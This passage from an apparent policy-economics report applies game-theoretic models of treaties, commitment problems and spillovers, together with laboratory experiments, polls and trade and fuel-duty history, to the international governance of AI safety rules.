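Permanent punishment leaves everybody at 20 when 80 is still available. The parties could agree to start again, and a government that expects this has little to fear from cheating. Conconi and Perroni raise this objection to their own model. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had authorised the European Union to retaliate against American tax breaks for exporters with measures worth $4 billion a year. Robert Zoellick, the American trade representative, had compared such retaliation to "dropping a nuclear bomb on the trade system".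 Writing in 2003, Conconi and Perroni thought the EU was unlikely to retaliate.

To answer the objection that a country might forgive a cheater early, the analysis allows only punishments that the punisher prefers to forgiving. A country that has cheated must return to 80, and for one round its partner stays at 40. In the example, the partner gets 4,000 in that round instead of the usual 3,200, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheater gets 1,600.

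Firms can't punish a government permanently, because they do better if they trust it again. Without a spillover, no amount of patience makes the promise of 80 credible. With the spillover alone, the patience threshold is one half, as before. With both problems it is 0.42, which is higher than the 0.27 under permanent punishment but still below one half. The foreign partner can punish the government when its own firms can't, so a treaty can help make the government's promise to those firms credible.

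This depends on how much harm crosses the border. If a fifth of the harm crosses instead of two fifths, the threshold with both problems rises to 0.75, and if less than about 16% crosses, a single round of punishment isn't enough for any government. Conconi and Perroni (2009), in *Do credible domestic institutions promote credible international agreements?*, reach the same conclusion more generally. Governments that can't bind themselves at home may find efficient policies easiest to sustain, and this is more likely when spillovers are large.

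The evidence they offer on actual governments is thin. In a World Bank survey of firms in about seventy countries, WTO members scored higher for credibility than non-members. Membership may have made these governments more credible, but credible governments may also have found it easier to join.

### Treaties that bind successors

A government may also want a treaty because it distrusts its successors. In Harstad and Kessler's model of this case, the commitment problem comes from present bias, which arises because parties rotate in office and each party values public money more when it controls the spending.

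β measures the bias. It is 1 when there is no bias and falls as the bias gets stronger. If a party has an even chance of holding office in any future year and values money 40% more when in power, β is 0.8. At that value, today's government wants future governments to cut pollution by 25% more than they will choose to. A treaty that takes effect next year lets today's government impose stricter cuts on future ones.

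In the standard theory, including Barrett's model, no more than three countries form a stable coalition. Harstad and Kessler find that the largest stable coalition is

2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/r²),

rounded down, where r is the harm that a unit of pollution does in each foreign country relative to the harm it does at home.

| Present bias | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
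| β = 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| β = 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The effect is strong for mostly local problems but disappears for wholly global ones (r = 1), where the coalition stays at three however biased governments are. With β at 0.8, a fourth country joins only if the harm in each foreign country is at most about 35% of the harm at home. The loss of control over a powerful AI system, or the release of a dangerous open-weight model, is probably close to r = 1. A flawed hiring system or a chatbot that harms schoolchildren does most of its damage where people use it. Present bias could therefore help governments form a broad treaty on such products, though these are the risks for which they least need one.

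These coalition sizes assume that members keep their word. If nobody can force them to, present bias can either help or hurt compliance. A government that expects weak policy from its successors has more reason to comply, because it would lose more if the treaty collapsed. But the harm from a collapse comes later, and a strongly biased government gives it little weight. The treaty also demands more when bias is strong, because its signatories wanted to bind their successors to stricter policy. Harstad and Kessler show that compliance fails unless β is greater than 1/δ − 1. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, β must be above 0.11, and if δ is 0.6, β must be above 0.67. If δ is 0.5 or below, no value of β is high enough.

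One example uses a discount factor of 0.9, r at 0.1 and an even chance that the other members abandon the treaty after a breach. Without present bias, a treaty that takes full account of harm among its members can't survive. With β at 0.8, up to 13 countries would comply, but only eight would join. With β at 0.2, 11 countries would join a binding treaty, but no more than seven would comply with one that nobody enforced. With β at 0.1, none would comply. For a wholly global risk, the same conditions never support more than two members. Two members might be enough for AI if only the United States and China mattered.

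Some treaties require the same of every member, however many members there are. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, for instance, requires each country to protect at least one wetland on its own territory. It began with 23 members in 1975 and now has 172. In the standard theory, nobody would join such a treaty, because joining doesn't make other members do more. Governments with present bias would join as long as the treaty requires at most 2(1 − β)/β more than they would do without it. With β at 0.8, that is 50% more.

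Between two countries that share a wholly global risk, this falls well short of the joint optimum, which would require 150% more. Harstad and Kessler call these treaties self-enforcing because a country that withdraws makes itself worse off in the future, but this overlooks what the country saves immediately. If a government could stop complying on the day it withdrew, their equations imply a limit of about 44% at a discount factor of 0.9. A notice period for withdrawal would restore the limit to 50%.

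In the 2025 version, Harstad and Kessler use the same argument to explain why the Paris Agreement on climate need not unravel if the United States leaves. Members that joined to bind their own successors still have that reason to stay. A government that can bind its successors through domestic law lacks this reason. But a successor that breaks a purely domestic promise can announce a new one without persuading anybody, while a treaty gives other countries a say. Harstad (2024) argues more broadly in *The Politics of Global Public Goods* that political forces that obstruct cooperation can also strengthen a carefully designed treaty.

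American AI policy has the kind of turnover this model describes. For example, a new administration dropped the 2023 requirement to share safety information. A treaty would have made that reversal harder. It would also have needed the support of a government that wanted its rules to outlast it, and governments that expect to stay in power have less reason to worry about that.

### Repeated rounds when firms are unprepared

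Repetition also helps when a government is tempted to give way because firms have not prepared, as in the earlier example of the untested AI product. The product was worth 45 to society with safety work, 20 without it, and nothing if the government blocked it. Suppose firms will do the work every year as long as the government has never allowed an untested product. If a firm skips the work anyway, the government loses 20 this year by blocking the product, or 25 in every later year by allowing it. It will block the product if its discount factor is at least 0.44.

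When a fifth of the harm falls on an identical neighbour, the government cares less about the harm its firms do and is more tempted to let the product through, so the threshold rises to 0.61. If the neighbour responds to a breach by dropping its own rule, the threshold falls to 0.53, so foreign punishment only partly offsets the added temptation.

In this example, the two problems together are harder to manage than the commitment problem alone, the opposite of the result in the pollution example. The reversal seems to depend on firms having made sunk investments before the government cheats. It may not apply to the AI rules that governments are most tempted to postpone.

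AI does suit repeated punishment in one respect. Firms decide how much safety work to do for each new generation of models, often within months of the last, so a government that loses their trust soon sees the effects. With power stations, those effects might take decades to appear.

### A race that may end

A threat to act later is weaker if the AI race may end before the threat can be carried out. Suppose a government gives next year a weight of 0.9, but each year there is a 50% chance that somebody wins the race for good, after which the agreement no longer matters. Next year's cooperation then has a weight of only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* models the end of a race the same way. From the fifth round on, its game has a 20% chance of stopping after each round, which gives a discount factor of 0.8.

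At 0.45, the joint optimum in the pollution example is sustainable with both problems but not with the spillover alone. If the parties can renegotiate, it is only barely sustainable with both. Harstad and Kessler's condition for compliance fails at every level of present bias.

This calculation assumes that the race is equally likely to end whether or not anyone cheats. If cheating makes a decisive win more likely, even patient governments may cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma between two racing countries, mutual restraint is worth 6 a year, cheating alone 7 and mutual acceleration 5. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 60 in total, and cheating followed by permanent mutual acceleration as punishment is worth 52. But if the cheater also has an even chance of winning within the year, and would then receive 7 every year, cheating is worth 61. *International Security Applications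 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the most worrying version of this, in which an actor risks a catastrophe to try to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond.

The results depend heavily on how quickly others respond, because a "round" in these models is the time between a breach and the reaction to it. If each side could detect a breach and respond within three months, the chance of a decisive win before the response would be about 16% instead of 50%, and the effective discount factor would rise from 0.45 to about 0.82.

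Leaders' horizons can also be shorter than their countries'. Conconi and Sahuguet, in *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, model a prisoner's dilemma between two long-lived countries whose leaders serve limited terms. In their model, full cooperation is sustainable only if the leaders can be re-elected. An American president in a second term can't be re-elected, so by this reasoning a treaty would depend on whether the president cared about the party's future or a personal legacy.

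### Unequal countries

Conconi and Perroni note that their analysis doesn't cover countries that differ in spillovers or in credibility. Even a small difference in spillovers can matter a lot. Suppose, in the example with spillovers alone, that 40% of the harm from country 1's developers falls on country 2, but only 30% of the harm from country 2's developers falls on country 1. Country 1 then needs a discount factor of at least 0.89 to keep to the joint optimum, while country 2 needs only 0.28, because country 1 gains more by cheating and suffers less when country 2 retaliates. If only 20% of the harm from country 2's developers fell on country 1, country 1 would be better off without the agreement, however patient it was.

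A country that supplies AI products to the rest of the world may well be in country 1's position. It would probably accept only a weaker agreement, or one that offered it something else in return.

Countries can also differ in how much they need outside help to keep their promises. *Conditional versus Unconditional Trade Concessions for Developing Countries* (Conconi and Perroni, 2011) models a small country that would gain from free trade but faces pressure to protect industries in which people have already invested. A large partner can cut its own tariffs either unconditionally or only while the small country keeps its tariffs at zero.

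An unconditional cut has an uncertain effect on how patient the small country must be to keep its promise. It makes protection less tempting, because fewer people invest in the protected industry, but it also reduces the harm from losing credibility. If supply and demand are linear, the two effects cancel exactly. A conditional cut reduces the temptation in the same way, and the small country loses the cut if it breaks its promise, so it always needs less patience with a conditional offer than with an unconditional one or none.

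By analogy, a large AI power could offer a smaller country access to advanced chips for as long as the smaller country enforced agreed safety tests. The offer would help only if the large power would really cut off a customer that stopped enforcing them. Conconi and Perroni set aside the question of credibility when they derive their result.

### Secret cheating

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees a breach as soon as it happens. Firms usually know whether their government is enforcing a rule, but a foreign government may not know that a laboratory is secretly training a forbidden system. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop advancing AI capabilities but continue safety research, and each pays to monitor the other. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter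 secret work costs each country no more than it gains by cooperating. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race.

The difficulty grows over time because compute, the supply of chips and data centres for AI, keeps expanding during the pause. In Gan's main example, it doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that cheated two years later would need only 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to discover the breach and restart its own work, so both sides need more monitoring. Once the time available falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens 18.9 months into the pause.

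If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, while at double the cost it couldn't begin. Joint safety research that both sides can verify would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the exact months shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But the direction of the result rests on the simple fact that a given amount of cheating takes less time with more chips. That time would shrink more slowly if the agreement also limited the growth of compute.

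In this model, similar countries find a pause harder to keep. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues also find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A gap in capability can therefore help countries keep a pause, but agreements are harder to keep when one country suffers more of the harm.

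Gan takes each country's interests as fixed and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, a drawback the model leaves out. Present bias would add a further problem, because monitoring costs money every year and its benefit is that breaches don't happen. A government that cut inspections to save money would weaken the agreement without breaking its rules.

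## Experiments on racing, commitment and cooperation

Models of racing and cooperation assume that players look ahead and choose the option with the best outcome for them. Experiments test how people respond to a rival's lead, to uncertainty and to pledges. They are weaker evidence about how states respond, because officials, legislators, intelligence services and firms bargain over a state's decisions.

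### A race between pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, pairs of people played as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice and position. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the one who chose unsafe development earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

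Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. The experimenters set the maximum in advance at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

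Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

As a benchmark, suppose each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The expected points over nine rounds are then as follows.

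| Player's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 6.8 |

Let p be the maximum risk. Against a safe rival, a player gets 59 points by staying safe, while an unsafe player wins 121.6 points and keeps them with probability 1 − p. Staying safe is therefore best if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, a player gets 5.4 points by staying safe and expects 68(1 − p) by being unsafe, so being unsafe is better if p is below 0.921. Below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe, and above 0.921 the only one is for both to be safe. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

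The 60% and 90% games are both stag hunts, but safe play requires much less trust in the 90% game. In the 60% game, a player should play safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, compared with 3% in the 90% game.

Participants didn't follow the benchmark. When the maximum risk was 10%, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time, whereas in the benchmark everyone races. They chose it 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and just as often at 90%, even though safety needs hardly any trust at that level.

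The prediction still fails when players can copy each other's last move. Playing safe whatever the rival does is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, copy safe moves from then on, and win by half a step with little risk. The predicted result is unsafe play throughout at 10% and 60%, and safe play throughout at 90%. The experimenters could fit a model to the actual choices only by assuming a lot of random behaviour.

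The gap between the 10% group and the other two is about a third of a standard deviation and is only just statistically significant. The experimenters had planned to compare 60% with 90%, found no difference, and added the 10% group later. That group also had a larger share of South Africans, 69% compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the gap is no longer significant. Attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice of gambles before the race, didn't predict unsafe choices.

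The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. After a rival had been unsafe, a player's odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 70%. This may overstate how much people react to each other, since some pairs were riskier than others throughout. Among players who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by about 90% in one analysis, but by about a third in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline.

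The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, as the title claims, is weaker still. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, but this result is barely significant and disappears in a slightly different regression. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimate points the other way, with those ahead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of temperament, because people who like taking risks tend to get ahead. The experimenters hadn't planned these analyses in advance.

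The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking than to the idea that they take risks because they are losing. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster in one country could harm its neighbours.

### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

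Games about climate change come closer to that situation. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether uncertainty about a catastrophe would stop people from cooperating. Participants contributed to a common effort, and if the total fell short of a threshold, the catastrophe hit everyone.

Suppose ten countries can each fund safety work at a cost of 1 per unit, and a catastrophe will cost each country 20 unless they fund at least 100 units in total. If the other nine have each funded 10 units, the last country gains by doing the same, because it spends 10 to avoid a loss of 20. If the others have funded none, it would have to spend 100 to avoid that loss, so it funds none either. This is a stag hunt, and countries that can talk to each other should manage to choose the better equilibrium, in which each funds 10 units.

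If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely, each unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one fortieth. That reduction is worth 5 to all ten countries together but only 0.5 to the country that provides the unit, which is less than the unit's cost. Every country would therefore rather leave the work to others, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

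In an experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that a known threshold for catastrophe made collective action almost certain, even when players didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

The theory also predicts a sharp dividing line between levels of uncertainty that prevent cooperation and levels that allow it. In the example, the line lies where the range of possible thresholds is 20 units wide, because a unit of safety work then benefits the country that pays for it by exactly what it costs. Narrowing the range from 40 to 25 units would therefore accomplish nothing, while narrowing it from 25 to 15 could make cooperation possible. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

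Pledges also become less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. Groups mostly propose, pledge and contribute the same amounts when the threshold is known, but when it is uncertain they pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge. Early signs that members are willing to contribute help groups cope with this uncertainty.

These results suggest that governments might cooperate more readily on AI if they knew which capabilities were dangerous than if they knew only that a disaster would be terrible. Nobody knows at what point a system would escape human control, and there may be no single point. But an agreed test for a specific dangerous capability could work like a known threshold if governments believed in it. Players in the laboratory believe in the threshold because the experimenter announces it and enforces the loss. Governments would have to persuade each other,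 and some would gain from arguing that the danger was further off.

### Policymakers who can and cannot commit

*Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (Van Huyck et al., 1995) isolates the commitment problem using a game in which a peasant decides how much to plant and a dictator decides how much of the harvest to take. As an illustration, suppose the peasant has 10 units of grain and planted grain doubles. If the dictator chooses after the harvest, a peasant who expects to lose all of it plants nothing, and the two have 10 units between them. If the dictator can first commit to taking 40%, the peasant plants everything, keeps 12 units and leaves the dictator with 8. In the experiment, the ability to commit significantly increased efficiency, consistent with the theory.

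This matches the temptation to tighten a rule after AI firms have invested. The temptation to relax a rule is closer to Kydland and Prescott's inflation problem, which Duffy and Heinemann (2021) studied in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*. According to the instructions for the commitment treatment, participants played in groups of five that stayed together for a series of rounds, after which the computer formed new groups.

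Because the game was repeated, a central bank without commitment could try to earn a reputation for keeping inflation low, but Duffy and Heinemann found that reputation was a poor substitute for commitment. They also tested weaker remedies, including non-binding announcements, policy transparency and decisions by committee. A minister who announces a start date for an AI rule, with no penalty for moving it, is making a non-binding announcement.

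Conconi and Perroni's most hopeful predictions about repeated cooperation depend on governments keeping their promises for fear of losing trust. If that fear seldom makes players keep their promises in a simple laboratory game, it may not work on an AI regulator whose leadership changes every few years. But a real regulator has advisers, a written record and more time to think than a participant in a short session.

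Konrad and Thum modeled two parties who negotiate over a public good, each knowing only its own costs. In their model, a party that commits to contributing before the talks makes an agreement less likely, possibly because it has less left to offer in return. *To Commit or not to Commit?* tested this prediction in the laboratory and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for people who care about more than their own payoff. A country that adopts strict AI rules before it negotiates may therefore weaken its bargaining position less than the model implies, though a lack of significance doesn't show that the effect is zero.

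### Whether support for AI rules depends on other countries

Weak rules abroad make a strict rule at home more difficult politically only if someone at home objects to the difference. When Gallup asked American adults about AI rules without mentioning a rival, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

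America's New Majority Project, a political organisation, polled people on AI policy before and after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, and people who hear a question twice with a warning in between can often guess what the pollster is looking for. The 14 points are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the warning's effect than to an estimate of it.

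Change Research found in March 2025 that most American voters wanted to maintain the country's lead in AI and slow China's development, though most also wanted stricter rules at home. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) reported that 43% of 3,488 adults thought American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, so a strict rule may be politically harder for a Republican government than for a Democratic one. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider leadership this important. Overall, 36% of respondents thought China was ahead, and 12% thought the United States was.

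An early survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned messages about an AI arms race between the two countries. Everyone read that the race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, which argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. Respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

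The article about staying ahead had little effect. The one about the risk of war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. But the people who read no article had also just heard about an arms race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the idea of a rival. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, and the correlation between their answers on the two was close to zero.

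Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, come closest to testing conditional support for AI rules. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical international agreements that varied randomly in who had drafted them, what they covered, how they were enforced, and whether 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries took part. People clearly preferred broad participation and also favoured some form of enforcement.

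This suggests that people are more willing to accept AI rules that others share. But respondents were choosing among agreements, not deciding whether their own country should keep a rule that a rival had dropped. The number of countries is also a weak guide to the race, because an agreement among 160 countries could still leave out the United States or China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, which fits the idea that people want shared rules where a rival's choices can hurt them.

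More direct evidence comes from research on foreign investment. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley ran survey experiments in the United States and China on foreign takeovers of domestic companies. They found that reciprocity, meaning how the other country treats such investments, strongly shaped what people wanted their own government to do. If people think about AI in the same way, a rival's weak rules would make strict rules at home harder to defend.

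A rival's promise of strict rules might not help much. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in the United States and China about whom they trusted to govern AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least. Voters who discount a foreign pledge will be slow to reward their own government for matching it, unless someone they trust more can confirm that the rival is complying.

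### Treatments that would combine both problems

No experiment appears to have combined a government's commitment problem and a cross-border spillover in one game. Two groups of players could each represent a country, with one player as the government and the rest as firms that can buy safety equipment. Four versions of the game would vary whether the government sets its rule before or after the firms buy equipment, and whether the harm from unsafe products stays at home or falls partly on the other country. With the payoffs from the pollution example, strictness should fall from 80 with neither problem to 20 with both.

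Repeating the game would test the more surprising prediction, that having both a commitment problem and a spillover can make cooperation easier. If each round had a 40% chance of leading to another, governments should be able to sustain a strictness of 80 when both problems are present but not when there is only a spillover. Duffy and Heinemann's result is a reason to doubt this prediction, because it relies on reputation. Another version could let the two governments sign a binding treaty after firms had invested. This would test whether the treaty helps when governments are tempted to relax the rule and does harm when they are tempted to seize the firms' returns.

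A survey experiment could measure how much weak AI rules abroad reduce political support for strict rules at home. Participants would read that their government was about to enforce a testing rule for powerful AI systems and that some domestic firms weren't ready. They would then be randomly assigned to read that China enforced the same rule, that China had just dropped it, or nothing about China. The differences between the groups in support for keeping the rule would give a first estimate of the effect. Researchers should also survey legislators, their staff and company executives, who may weigh safety differently from voters.

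## Evidence from trade, climate and monetary policy

Governments have made and broken promises about tariffs, fuel taxes and inflation for decades, with far higher stakes than in any laboratory game. Trade policy offers the most direct evidence on whether an international agreement can help a government keep its domestic promises.

### Tariffs and promises to domestic industry

When cheaper imports hurt an industry, the government may want to help its workers with a tariff. Some of those workers could move to other industries, and their decision depends partly on the tariff they expect. If the government sets the tariff after they decide, it no longer has to worry about encouraging them to stay, just as it no longer has to worry about encouraging construction on a flood plain once the houses are built. It therefore sets a higher tariff than it would have promised beforehand. Workers expect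 this, so too many of them stay.

Tariffs also have a spillover because foreign exporters bear part of the cost when they accept lower prices to keep selling, as Staiger (1999) explains in *The Economics of GATT*. The spillover and the commitment problem both push tariffs up, so one agreement might relieve both. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the main such agreement until the WTO took over its role.

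In *Do GATT Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?*, Staiger and Tabellini (1999) compared two kinds of American trade decision. In the Tokyo Round of GATT negotiations, which ended in 1979, the United States agreed to cut tariffs by a general formula but could exclude particular industries. Under GATT's escape clause, it could temporarily protect an industry that imports had injured. Both decisions required the government to weigh helping an industry against the cost of protection, but GATT rules made only the Tokyo Round decisions hard to change later. Staiger and Tabellini found that the government gave more weight to the cost of keeping workers and production in the wrong industries in the Tokyo Round than under the escape clause. They concluded that GATT rules helped it make commitments to its own industries that it couldn't have made otherwise.

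Their earlier study, *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (1991), shows how such a test works. It covers 40 presidential decisions under the escape clause, 15 of which gave some protection, and 201 industries in the Tokyo Round. The Tokyo Round formula cut a tariff of x percent to 14x/(14 + x) percent, so a 14% tariff should have fallen to 7%. If it fell only to 11%, the industry had an exclusion of four percentage points.

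In theory, a government that can commit gives less protection where protection would keep a lot of labour from moving to other industries. Staiger and Tabellini measured this effect by dividing the wages of an industry's production workers by domestic consumption of its product. A higher ratio never significantly reduced protection in the escape-clause decisions, and did so in only one of four versions of the Tokyo Round analysis. The results fitted the theory better in a second test, which used the average wage instead. But all the variables together explained at most 15% of the variation in exclusions, and they called these early results "far from conclusive".

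In a comment published with the 1991 study, the economist Michael Moore objected that Congress helps decide how much discretion the president has, so the two kinds of decision might differ for political reasons as well as because of GATT. *What Do Trade Negotiators Negotiate About?*, which examines market-access commitments in the WTO, finds broad support for the idea that trade agreements deal with spillovers, but only tentative support for the idea that they help governments commit. Credibility at home may be mostly a by-product of agreements that governments sign for other reasons.

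### WTO membership and credibility

WTO members' higher credibility scores, which Conconi and Perroni plot for seventy countries, are much weaker evidence. The scores run from 1 to 6 and come from a World Bank survey of businesses. Brunetti, Kisunko and Weder, in *Economic Growth with ‘Incredible’ Rules*, describe an early version of the survey that covered almost 3,000 firms in 58 countries. The score averages answers about how predictable new rules are, whether a change of government brings policy surprises, how safe people and property are from crime, how predictable the courts are, and how common bribes are. A government that kept every promise could still score badly because of theft. Governments also had to agree to the survey, and five refused, so some of the least credible may be missing.

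Even a perfect score couldn't show whether membership makes governments credible or credible governments join more easily. Good courts could also make governments credible and help them join. The plot shows each country only once, so it can't show whether scores rose after countries joined.

In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, Tang and Wei (2008) study developing countries that joined GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001. In the year before they joined, their growth relative to other developing countries was about 2.4 percentage points higher than it had been earlier, and growth stayed high for several years. Until the end of 1994, some countries could join by sending a notification, without promising reforms. The gains came entirely from the countries that had to go through demanding negotiations, and the gains were larger where governance was weak. Tang and Wei suggest that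 outside commitments can partly replace good institutions at home.

But this comparison does not separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the reforms themselves. The countries that negotiated hard changed more of their policies and also bound themselves to keep the changes, so the reforms might have raised growth even if they had not been binding. Investment should respond most to a credible promise, but its increase could be due to chance.

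Outside commitments don't always help. Tang and Wei cite a study by Barro and Lee, which found that International Monetary Fund programmes don't generally raise a participating country's growth and may lower it. The conditions may not suit the country, and a government can reverse its reforms when the programme ends, whereas WTO obligations last as long as the country is a member.

### Britain's fuel duty

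The British government dropped its main promise on fuel tax in 1999, a year before the fuel blockades that Conconi and Perroni use as their example of a government giving up a tough environmental policy. From 1993, a "fuel duty escalator" had raised the tax on petrol and diesel every year by more than inflation. The extra rise was 3% at first, then 5%, and 6% from 1997, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. A British paper for the G8 Environmental Futures Forum (2000) gave lower carbon dioxide emissions from transport as the escalator's main stated aim. In November 1999 the government abolished the escalator, replacing a rule with discretion. A minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament, confirmed that the government would now set the duty one Budget at a time.

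Oil prices then climbed, and protesters blockaded fuel depots in the autumn of 2000. That November the government froze the duty until at least April 2002, at a cost of £560 million, and promised lower duty on cleaner fuels, as Accountancy Age reported in *Pre-Budget statement*. The chancellor, Gordon Brown, denied trying to appease the protesters.

The freeze alone is weak evidence of a commitment problem, because expensive oil already gave drivers a reason to use less fuel. The longer record is stronger evidence. The Institute for Fiscal Studies noted in 2005 that no Budget since the end of the escalator had raised the duty by more than inflation. A later government froze it from 2011, and by 2018 ministers were announcing the ninth consecutive freeze, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Is there enough fuel in the fiscal tank for another duty freeze?* Fuel taxes remain hard to defend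 when prices rise. In April 2026, the Irish government temporarily cut its duty after protesters blocked roads and depots.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Britain had to cut greenhouse gases to 12.5% below their 1990 level by 2008–12. This didn't save the fuel duty escalator, because the treaty covered total emissions and Britain could drop one tax without breaking it. Similarly, a government could drop a particular testing rule without breaking an AI treaty that set only a general safety goal. Foreign competition may also have added to the pressure on the escalator. The measures of November 2000 included a plan to tax foreign lorries, as edie reported in *Brown's pre-budget gets thumbs down from environmentalists*.

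The Treasury estimated that fuel duty rises since 1996 would save between 1 and 2.5 million tonnes of carbon by 2010, according to edie's *UK fuel tax earmarked for public transport*. That figure is an estimate of the tax's effect. Measuring the harm from the commitment problem would require knowing whether drivers and car makers doubted before 1999 that the fuel duty escalator would continue, and so put off buying or designing more efficient vehicles.

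### Treaties that leave room to cheat

Governments sometimes create a commitment problem on purpose. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers an explanation of why democracies sign hundreds of environmental treaties that have no effective enforcement. In its model, a government negotiates a treaty and then faces an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or pay a penalty. The median voter, whose vote decides the election, finds compliance more burdensome than a "green" party does and less burdensome than a "brown" party does.

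Suppose the cost of complying is 2 for the green party, 5 for the median voter and 8 for the brown party. If the penalty is above 8, both parties will comply, so the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer either. If it is between 2 and 8, only the green party will comply, and either government can use that difference to win votes. A green government sets the penalty just below 8, so that the voter loses 5 if the green party wins and almost 8 if the brown party does. A brown government sets it just above 2, so that the voter loses 5 under the green party and only a little over 2 under the brown one.

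In Harstad and Kessler's theory, a government signs a treaty to bind its successors. In the model discussed here, a government that cares enough about staying in office deliberately avoids binding its successor, even when a strong treaty would be better for everyone.

Governments also promise too much in weak treaties. Suppose the first unit of pollution control is worth 10 to the foreign country, each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before, and every unit costs the government 4. A treaty that both parties would honour requires 6 units. Now suppose there is an even chance that the next government will do 4 units less than the treaty requires. The best promise rises to 8 to make up for the possible shortfall, and the country delivers either 8 or 4.

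Battaglini and Harstad find this pattern in the Kyoto Protocol. Vice President Al Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, pushed American negotiators to accept a 7% cut in emissions instead of a return to 1990 levels. The administration hoped that the 2000 elections would make ratification easier, but George W. Bush won and abandoned the treaty. Canada's Liberal government promised a 6% cut and ratified the treaty. The Conservatives took office in 2006 and withdrew in 2011, by which time emissions were more than 30% above the target. In Australia, a conservative government signed but didn't ratify, and Labor ratified as soon as it won power in 2007.

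In these cases, compliance depended on who won elections, but governments may not have intended this when they wrote the Kyoto Protocol. Compliance would also have depended on elections if the treaty was weak only because its members couldn't agree on penalties.

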